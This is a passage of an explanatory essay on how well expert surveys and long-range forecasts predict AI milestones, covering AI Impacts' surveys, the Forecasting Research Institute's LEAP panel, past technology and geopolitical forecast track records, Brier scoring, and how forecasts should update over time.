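Individual researchers differ far more than this. The individual curves in *2022 AI expert survey results* cover almost every combination of date and probability. Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Surveying more people doesn't reduce such disagreement. The 2023 survey had about four times as many respondents as the one before, which roughly halves the uncertainty about the average opinion but doesn't show whether that opinion is right.

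AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 50% dates moved earlier again, to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. These dates reflect what researchers thought almost two years before publication, when METR had not yet published its first task horizons and none of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

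### Who answers

A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who ignore the invitation would answer like those who accept it. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

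Only 15% of the people invited responded, and they gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Suppose the other 85% would have given it a 40% chance by that year. The average for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40%, or 41.5%, and the 50% date would move to about 2054 if the curve kept its general shape. That would undo about half of the 13-year shift since 2022.

The survey team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely, but researchers with the same job and background can still disagree, and nobody knows what those who didn't reply think.

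The bias could also be in the other direction. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The response rate also fell to 10%. If people at those companies expect faster progress than academics do, as their public statements suggest, having too few of them in the sample makes the survey's dates later.

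### The gap between tasks and occupations

The oddest result is the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 50% date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 56 years later in 2024. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people who answered them are unlikely to be the cause.

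Respondents may have been thinking of adoption when they answered about occupations. Both questions told them not to, but Grace and colleagues think some may have done so anyway, since it is natural to picture an automated occupation as one in which people no longer work. The gap would then be the adoption lag that respondents expected. A 69-year lag would be long but not absurd, given that countries took 49 years on average to adopt electricity.

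The rest of the FAOL curve doesn't fit a simple lag, however. If FAOL were HLMI plus 69 years of adoption, every point on its curve would be 69 years later, and its 10% date would be 2096. It is actually 2037, only ten years after HLMI's. A very uncertain lag, close to zero in some cases and centuries long in others, could produce both gaps, but a constant yearly chance for each milestone is a simpler description. A yearly chance of 2.8% gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, while 0.74% gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The two average curves therefore have nearly the same shape between these points, with FAOL's stretched to almost four times the length of HLMI's.

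The ratio also changed little from one survey to the next. FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024, while the gap in years fell from 104 to 69 to 56. If respondents had been adding a fixed lag, the gap in years would have stayed about the same. Three surveys are too few to prove much, and researchers may have come to expect faster adoption. Still, the pattern fits better with the FAOL question making everything seem further away than with respondents forecasting adoption separately.

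Differences in wording could make the FAOL dates later than the HLMI dates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL dates may allow for wars or other disasters. That alone can't explain much of the gap. If the HLMI curve is right and the FAOL dates differ only by including a chance that a disaster stops progress for good, that chance would have to be about 46% to move the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Even then, the 10% date would be about 2030, but the FAOL 10% date is 2037.

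The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before asking about all occupations, the researchers asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also asked each person to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. Respondents know these jobs best, and they may have thought of the difficult parts of their own work just before giving a date for FAOL. Someone who considers "every task" in the abstract has no such list in mind. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

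The gap still shows inconsistency across the researchers, though not within any one person's answers. Randomly chosen groups from the same pool gave dates several decades apart for milestones that, read literally, are almost the same. If all the researchers had held settled beliefs about when machines will surpass people at everything, the wording wouldn't have mattered so much. Many probably worked out an answer on the spot, and the wording influenced what they considered.

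Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* finds more inconsistencies. For example, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. Zvi thinks this makes no sense, because a machine that beats people at everything is already vastly better. He overstates the case slightly, since a machine could be far ahead at most jobs and barely ahead at the last one. But 10% is still hard to reconcile with most respondents' view that progress had been speeding up.

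Grace and colleagues accept that effects of this size make even the average answer to a particular question an unreliable guide. They cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they first saw examples of other unlikely events.

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about AGI, which it defined much more precisely than AI Impacts had defined HLMI.

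For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, judged against human performance in 2025. As in the last section, it can cost up to five times as much as human labour. The wording isn't quite settled, because in a footnote the institute describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, and the top performer can be far better than someone at the 90th percentile.

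The institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same chance and the year 2047.

In its heading, the institute wrote that the median forecast was for AGI "by 2050", which leaves out the condition. The year 2050 is the median only among the futures in which agreement comes before 2100. To get the overall chance by any date, one has to multiply by 80%:

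| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises steadily from 2050 to 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, so the unconditional median is seven or eight years later than the year in the heading. The chance never reaches 90% this century, so the 80% interval extends past 2100. The calculation is approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

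The difference between the conditional and unconditional medians grows as the overall chance falls. A forecaster who gives AGI only a 45% chance before 2100 could still have a conditional median of 2035, if she thinks AGI will arrive either soon or not for a very long time. Her unconditional median would be after 2100 or never.

#### Forecasting a vote

The question also depends on what panelists will say rather than directly on what AI can do. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, where a group's agreed opinion settles a question that no measurement can. The method is attractive for a milestone as vague as AGI, but the chance that most panelists agree AGI exists isn't the same as the chance that it exists. If AGI arrives in 2045 and half the panel disputes it until 2050, an accurate forecaster should answer 2050.

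Forecasts are easier to misread when a question asks what share of the panel will choose an answer. Suppose a forecaster is sure that 30% of panelists will describe progress by 2030 as rapid. She should answer 30%, even though she sees no chance of a majority saying so and may hold any view about whether progress will really be rapid. Reporting her answer as a 30% probability of rapid progress would be a mistake.

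The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem when it presented the panel's first results, and titotal published a full account of the error. According to comments under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, it revised both the report and the post after readers objected to how it treated a question of this kind. The AGI question of 2026 is better in this respect because its answers are real probabilities, although they are probabilities of a majority vote.

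The vote may never take place, because the institute introduced LEAP as a three-year project and there may be no panel left to ask in 2050. Panelists have to imagine what people like themselves would say then, when their idea of intelligence may have changed over the decades. This would hardly matter for a question about 2028.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

A common objection to all such dates is that experts have always expected AI in about 20 years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for this in a collection of past predictions, many of which put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. But the collection was small and included only predictions that people had chosen to publish. Someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to announce a date, and someone who predicts it for next year is soon proved wrong. Published predictions could therefore cluster around 20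 years even if most people's beliefs don't.

Surveys are a better test because they also collect the opinions of people who would never have volunteered a date. The AI Impacts surveys put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The predicted date therefore moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas it would have moved eight years later if researchers had kept it at a constant distance.

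An older poll doesn't fit the objection well either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The poll first appeared in short form in 2014, when those years were 26 to 36 years away. A decade later, AI Impacts got 2047 and then 2042. The samples and questions differed, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but the date stayed roughly the same across these surveys while the wait became shorter.

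The two latest waits, 24 and 18 years, fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, but this is little evidence for or against the objection so far. A survey in 2030 would be more informative, because researchers who still expected HLMI in 2042 would then put it 12 years away, while researchers who always say "20 years" would answer 2050.

### Telling belief from wording

A difference between two survey dates most clearly reflects a difference in belief when different people answer the same question at the same time. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach a task horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public. METR measures this task horizon, so respondents had little room to interpret the milestone differently. Grace and colleagues also gave all their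 respondents the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it 11 years earlier than the others.

Experts on the same panel can also disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 question about whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

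Changes over time in the AI Impacts series probably also mostly reflect changes in belief. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016, and the 2023 survey kept them nearly unchanged. The 2023 survey covered more venues than the 2022 one, but this didn't seem to affect opinions much. The form of the question can't explain the shift either, because in 2023 even the form that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two forms combined in 2022. A 2019 follow-up by other researchers is much harder to place in the series because they reworded many of the questions.

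The 17-year difference between answers to the two forms of the HLMI question comes from their wording. Wording very probably also explains most of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, although some respondents may have been expressing a real belief about adoption.

Comparisons between separate surveys combine the effects of different definitions, respondents and methods. HLMI is in most respects a harder milestone than the panel's AGI, since it includes physical work and every task, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Going by the definitions, HLMI should have the later date, yet AI Impacts got 2042 for HLMI, while the institute, whose respondents answered more than a year later, got 2050 for AGI. Different respondents, the requirement that a majority agree, and AI Impacts' assumption of undisrupted science could all have contributed, but no one can separate their effects using the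 published results.

A looser definition of AGI can produce a much earlier date. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it described as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, about two decades before the panel's 2050. The sample is small and nobody knows how representative it is, but even a large, representative sample could have given a very different date from the panel's, because the milestone was much easier.

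The surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when a milestone will arrive. Researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2016 and 2024 moved their date 19 years earlier, a change that is hard to attribute to wording. Anyone who needs a date from the 2023 survey would do better to quote both 2040 and 2057, with the question that produced each, than 2047 alone.

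## How past forecasts of ten years or more turned out

Nobody can yet check whether 2040, 2057 or some other year is the right date for HLMI. But people have published forecasts for twenty or thirty years ahead since at least the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of such forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that makes similar forecasts about its own work. He found it hard to learn much from the old forecasts, for reasons that also apply to many AI forecasts.

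### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts were too vague to judge clearly as right or wrong. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That was right if beating people at chess is enough, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but wrong if the machine has to be generally intelligent.

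Judging even a precise forecast requires a rule for how close is close enough. In 1972 forecasters expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high, or about five years too early. Sometimes suitable data are also missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at 232 million by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

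Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their calibration. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if she gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90%. A high score may also only mean that the questions were easy, so Muehlhauser wanted a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time, but few of the old exercises had one. As far as he could tell, the organisers of even the most famous exercises never checked whether the forecasts had been right.

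The lack of stated probabilities matters when judging the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted it as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% passed. The experts gave high ratings to the widespread use of computers in business, and low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

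For such bold forecasts, 45% could be respectable, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. They may have meant that they expected that many to come true, or only that they thought most had a good chance. To interpret the remark, Muehlhauser uses a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the first list should have had a probability above 83%. On that reading, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser grants that this reading is disputable, since they also denied that they were trying to predict the future.

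### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and requiring a probability for each. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a slightly different list. They also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

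Over the two years, 15 of the forecasters on nuclear proliferation and 9 of those on borders were specialists, meaning that they had worked on the subject professionally. Most of the others were experts in other fields, so they were a demanding comparison group for the specialists.

#### The Brier score

Tetlock and his co-authors scored each answer with the Brier score. If f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

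Brier score = (f − x)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f, the score she should expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the second part, and the first part is smallest when she states exactly what she believes.

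When events are rare, 0.25 is a very easy score to beat. Someone who always says 0% gets a score equal to the share of events that happen, which was 12% for proliferation over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other always states the frequency with which changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the average scores:

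| Subject and lead time | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

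Over all three lead times, the average error on proliferation was 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for other forecasters. On borders, it was 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors grew with lead time about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

Some of that growth in error was unavoidable, because more borders change in 25 years than in 5, and the frequency rule's error grows too. The border forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The proliferation specialists' errors were still half the rule's at 25 years.

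A second measure, which doesn't depend on how common the events are, is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, that the proliferation specialists scored 98% at 5 years and 97% at 25, while the others fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from 86% to 75%. At 25 years, then, the forecasters could still tell likely border changes from unlikely ones, but much less well than at 5.

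The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear proliferation was easier to forecast than border changes because its causes are more regular. To build a bomb, a country needs certain materials and skills, and a government that thinks the bomb is worth the sanctions. Borders change for many local reasons, so someone who understands Quebec may know little about Eritrea. Tetlock and colleagues found this explanation convincing, though it was offered after the results were known.

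#### How much rests on a few events

Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. On average, the specialists had given each of them a 71% to 75% chance over 25 years, while the other forecasters had given 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, but it had not tested a bomb by 2022. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers as if Iran had succeeded, the specialists kept their lead. The comparison still rests on only three events, regardless of the number of forecasters.

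The problem is worse for an event that can happen only once, such as the arrival of AGI. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better score. If someone had, the specialists would have got the worse score, and neither outcome would show which probability was right.

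#### Averaging and adding up risk

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every lead time, and improved it most at 25 years. The reason is partly arithmetic. For any group,

Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

If two people give an event a 20% and an 80% chance and it happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is lower by 0.09, the variance of the two forecasts. A group's average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it gains more when they disagree more, as forecasters did here about distant events.

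A more elaborate method, which tries to combine the different information people have, did best at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that most of the disagreement at that range was noise, so there was little special knowledge to combine.

The forecasters were less good at working out how risk builds up over time. If an event has the same chance f in every period, its chance of happening within T periods is

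1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a 1% chance each year compounds to 63% over a century, and a 20% chance in five years compounds to 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. The answers fitted compounding better than simple addition, but people who gave at least 10% for the first five years usually gave probabilities that were too low for the later dates. They seem to have adjusted too little from their first number. They may instead have expected the risk to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues don't think it did in that period.

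The same mistake would make AI dates too late. Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 20% chance of arriving in each decade. Her 50% date is then 31 years away, and the consistent answer for her chance within 50 years is 67%. If she instead stays close to 20% and says 45%, her 50% date seems to be more than 50 years away. This could partly explain why AI Impacts got later dates when it asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, though nobody has tested that.

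#### Why the questions were easier than most

Tetlock and his co-authors chose slow-moving subjects on purpose. They wanted questions on which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years, to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. They described this as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

The forecasters also had only about a minute for each country and could answer only in steps of 10%. They rounded 65% of their answers to zero. More time and a finer scale might have produced better forecasts. The choice of subject is a bigger limitation here, because it means the results can't show how well anyone forecasts fast change over 25 years.

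### Technology forecasts

Studies of technology forecasts differ widely on how accurate they are. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) call long-range forecasts "quite accurate", with an average score of 0.76. They contrast this with a success rate of only 14% in an earlier study of technology forecasts. Most of that gap could come from what each study counted as a success.

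Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, accepting a tested prototype anywhere in the world and giving half marks for partial success. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

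This tests whether a technology appeared but hardly tests when, since one that appeared in 1999 counted as much as one that appeared in 2019. Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". They had no baseline for comparison, and one forecast, that a tank munition would be laser-guided, may not have been bold in the 1990s. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. They still repeated the figure in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) to support using such forecasts to manage NATO's research.

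Kott and Perconti describe a smaller study with a similar result. In 1981 experts predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

The study with the 14% success rate, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), had a much stricter rule. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. If a forecast made in 1996 predicted something for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true. It would fail under the 30% rule, which required the event to happen between 2013 and 2027.

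#### A larger test of dates

Carie Mullins, a co-author of that study, later applied the same rule to more subjects at Open Philanthropy's request. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) took 761 usable forecasts with lead times of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team could establish the outcomes of 435 and analysed 423, leaving out 12 with very large errors. Of those 423 forecasts, 152 (36%) succeeded.

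| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright's panel | 100 technologies, 33 years ahead | It had arrived by 2000 | 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | It existed by 2020 | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies, 11 or more years ahead | It arrived within 30% of the lead time | 14% |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts on six subjects, 10 to 36 years ahead | It arrived within 30% of the lead time, or within the range the forecaster gave | 36% |

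Mullins allowed larger errors for more distant forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Under this rule, the success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 34% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for more than 20 years. Similar rates are what one would expect if errors in the date grow in proportion to lead time, as they do when a forecaster misjudges the rate of progress.

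Mullins's other measure doesn't confirm this. For 236 of the forecasts, her team found the year they came true. The average error was about six years and didn't clearly increase with lead time. But that average excludes forecasts that hadn't come true, which may have the largest errors.

The same gap in the data makes it hard to say whether people tend to predict things too early or too late. Among the events that happened, errors in the two directions roughly balanced. The exception was a 1964 study in which the research organisation RAND polled experts. The events that happened came about six years earlier than forecast, on average, but only a third of the forecast events had happened. Some may have happened before the forecast was made. The RAND experts expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

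#### Trends and experts

Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time in Mullins's data, compared with 38% for models, 31% for scenarios and 17% for expert opinion. Mullins estimates that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concludes that every method beats guessing. Her test can't support that conclusion for expert opinion, because it showed only that the experts weren't significantly worse than guessing. Muehlhauser doesn't find the guessing baseline convincing.

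All but one of the expert forecasts came from that single RAND study, so the comparison may reflect the study's choice of questions as much as the experts' ability. The trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% to 68%. Still, Fye and colleagues found the same pattern in different data. The events experts predicted were the most likely to happen, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

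Measured trends may also explain why computing has been easier to forecast than most technologies. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, reports that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. By 1967 computers had been getting better and cheaper for years, and they continued to, whereas there was no such trend for nuclear explosives in mining.

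### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters have trends to extend, and this record is a reason to prefer a date based on a trend to one based only on opinion. The record of computing forecasts is also mildly encouraging. But to be right, forecasters in 1967 needed the trend to continue only until computers were common in business. Someone forecasting AGI also has to say what point on the trend counts as AGI, which forecasters can get badly wrong, as the RAND experts did with "high-IQ machines".

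Mullins's results also give a rough idea of how wide a date range should be. If the forecast year is the median and the actual waits follow a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of the logarithm has to be about 0.66 for 36% of events to fall within 30% of the lead time on either side of the forecast year. The 80% interval for a milestone forecast ten years ahead would then run from about 4 to 23 years, and for one twenty years ahead from about 9 to 47. With the 49% success rate of trend forecasts, the ten-year interval narrows to between 5 and 18 years. With the experts' 17%, it runs from less than 2 years to about 60. These figures mix very different subjects and leave out the chance that an event never happens, so they are useful only as a check on other estimates.

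Tetlock's results apply less well to AI. Few borders move in any given decade, so his forecasters could usually be right by predicting no change. AI has no comparable base rate, and predicting no change would have failed badly in recent years. Specialists may have an advantage in forecasting capabilities if building a more capable system resembles building a nuclear bomb, with known inputs and a fairly regular relation between effort and result. The reactions of governments and employers seem more like the border questions, on which specialists did no better than anyone else.

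People who forecast AI today have some advantages over Kahn and Wiener. Many state probabilities, some have trained in calibration, and they can draw on surveys of thousands of researchers. At least some of this probably helps, but nobody has yet shown that it improves forecasts twenty years ahead, because forecasters haven't worked this way for long enough.

There is very little evidence on the accuracy of deployment forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite a forecasting project called TechCast, which predicted when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries and reported typical errors of only one to three years on forecasts made ten years ahead. But the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

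The record is worse for aggregate effects. Only 19% of the economic forecasts in Mullins's data succeeded, the lowest rate of her six subjects and about what she would expect from guessing. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, one of the weaker methods, so the low rate may be partly due to the method.

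## Testing AI forecasts before their dates arrive

Albright could score Kahn and Wiener's forecasts because the year 2000 had come. A forecast that puts HLMI in 2042 can't be scored that way for another 16 years, but there is already some evidence about it, including the fact that HLMI hasn't arrived yet.

### What uneventful years do to a date

The lognormal belief from the first section, with a median wait of 10 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, gives the event a 24% chance of happening in the first five years. If those years pass without it, the forecaster has to rule them out and divide each later probability by 0.76, so that the remaining 76% becomes 100%. Her new median is year 13.6, because half of the rescaled probability lies beyond it.

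Her date has moved 3.6 years later in five years, though she has only applied her original belief. The remaining wait is 8.6 years, down from 10. Her probability that the event happens by year 10 has dropped from 50% to 34%, and the late end of her 80% interval has moved from year 36 to year 42. If she had also given "never" a 20% chance at the start, that chance would now be 25%. People who remember only her first date may complain that she keeps postponing it, but she has to do so to stay consistent with her original belief.

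How far the date should recede depends on how spread out the belief was. All of these start with a median of 10 years:

| Belief at the start | Median after 5 uneventful years | Median after 10 uneventful years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.3 | year 10.0 | year 12.2 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.5 | year 10.5 | year 14.0 |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | year 13.6 | year 19.6 |
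| Constant yearly chance | year 15 | year 20 |

Readers can use this to check stated intervals. Suppose a forecaster's median is 10 years away and her log standard deviation is 0.3, which gives an 80% interval of about 7 to 15 years. If five years pass without the event, her date should stay where it was. If it slips by a year every year, with no bad news about progress to explain the slips, she is forecasting as if the yearly chance were constant, which would imply an 80% interval of 1.5 to 33 years.

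Despite this effect, AI forecasters have moved many of their dates earlier in recent years, because they have also had plenty of other news, most of it about fast progress.

### How slowly waiting separates two forecasters

Non-arrival is also evidence about which of two forecasters is closer to the truth, though it is weaker than most people would guess. Imagine one forecaster with a median of 3 years and another with a median of 15, both of whom think the yearly chance is constant. The chance of getting through t years without the event is then

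2^(−t/median)

The chance of five years passing without the event is 31% on the early forecaster's view and 79% on the late forecaster's. Five uneventful years are therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the late forecaster is right. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now put a 72% chance on the late forecaster being the better guide and 28% on the early one, even though the early forecaster's median date passed two years ago.

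After ten years without the event, the ratio favoring the later view rises to about 6, and it takes 16 years to reach 20. If the medians were 15 and 30 years, the ratio would be only 1.1 after five years. The event's arrival wouldn't settle which view was right either. Arrival tomorrow would be five times as likely under the early view as under the later one, and arrival after 8.7 years would be equally likely under both.

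The evidence builds up slowly because both beliefs are so spread out. If the two forecasters kept their medians of 3 and 15 years but had narrower lognormal beliefs, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, five years without the event would be 23 times as likely under the later forecast as under the earlier one. People who commit to a narrow range can therefore find out within a few years that they were wrong, while those who hedge widely may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

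### What revisions can reveal

Forecasters also revise their numbers, and readers can test the revisions without knowing the outcome. Someone who is sure that next month she will give a milestone a 60% chance has no good reason to say 40% today. More generally,

probability now = sum over all possible news of (chance of that news) × (probability after it)

In the lognormal example, the chance of the event by year 10 starts at 50%. There is a 24% chance that the event happens in the first five years, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 76% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to 34%. The large rise is less likely than the modest fall, so they balance, and the average forecast is 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 34%, or 50% apart from rounding.

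A forecast is at fault if someone could have predicted its drift on average, but a long run of small moves in one direction needn't be a fault. Two results help to spot poorly formed probabilities. A well-formed probability that starts at p will reach a higher level q at most p/q of the time. The squares of all its changes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, add up on average to p(1 − p). For a probability that starts at 50%, that total is 0.25, and monthly swings of 10 points would reach it in 25 months. A forecaster whose probabilities swing like that on many questions is overreacting to news.

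These rules don't apply to median dates, because a median isn't an average. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 45% chance that AGI will arrive in 2035 and a 55% chance that it will arrive in 2060, so her median is 2060. New evidence can only leave that median where it is or move it 25 years earlier, so she knows the direction of any change in advance, even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs.

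In the lognormal example, the median instead drifts later, from 10 years after the start to an average of 11.1 once five years have passed. This average covers all possible futures and uses the actual date where the event has already happened. The mean, averaged the same way, stays at 16.5 years. A fair test of revisions has to track the probability that the event happens by a fixed date, such as "AGI by 2035", but most published series give only the median year.

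### The Metaculus dates

The Metaculus series for general AI has this problem. Its median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, even though time passing without general AI arriving would by itself have moved the date later. The medians aren't enough to establish that forecasters should have seen this drift coming, although it looks that way.

As a rough estimate, if the 2020 forecast was lognormal with a median of 50 years until AGI and a log standard deviation of 1, it gave AGI about a 9% chance of arriving by 2033. That chance is now about 50%. A well-formed probability should rise from 9% to 50% at most 18% of the time (9/50). With a log standard deviation of 1.5, the starting chance is 18% and the limit is 37%. One series of forecasts can't show whether the forecasters of 2020 were very unsure and had a fairly ordinary surprise, or were more confident and had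 a rarer one.

Many people have also joined Metaculus since 2020, and if the newcomers expect general AI sooner, the median date moves earlier without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus has more than one question about general AI, each with different requirements, so dates quoted in different years may refer to milestones of different difficulty.

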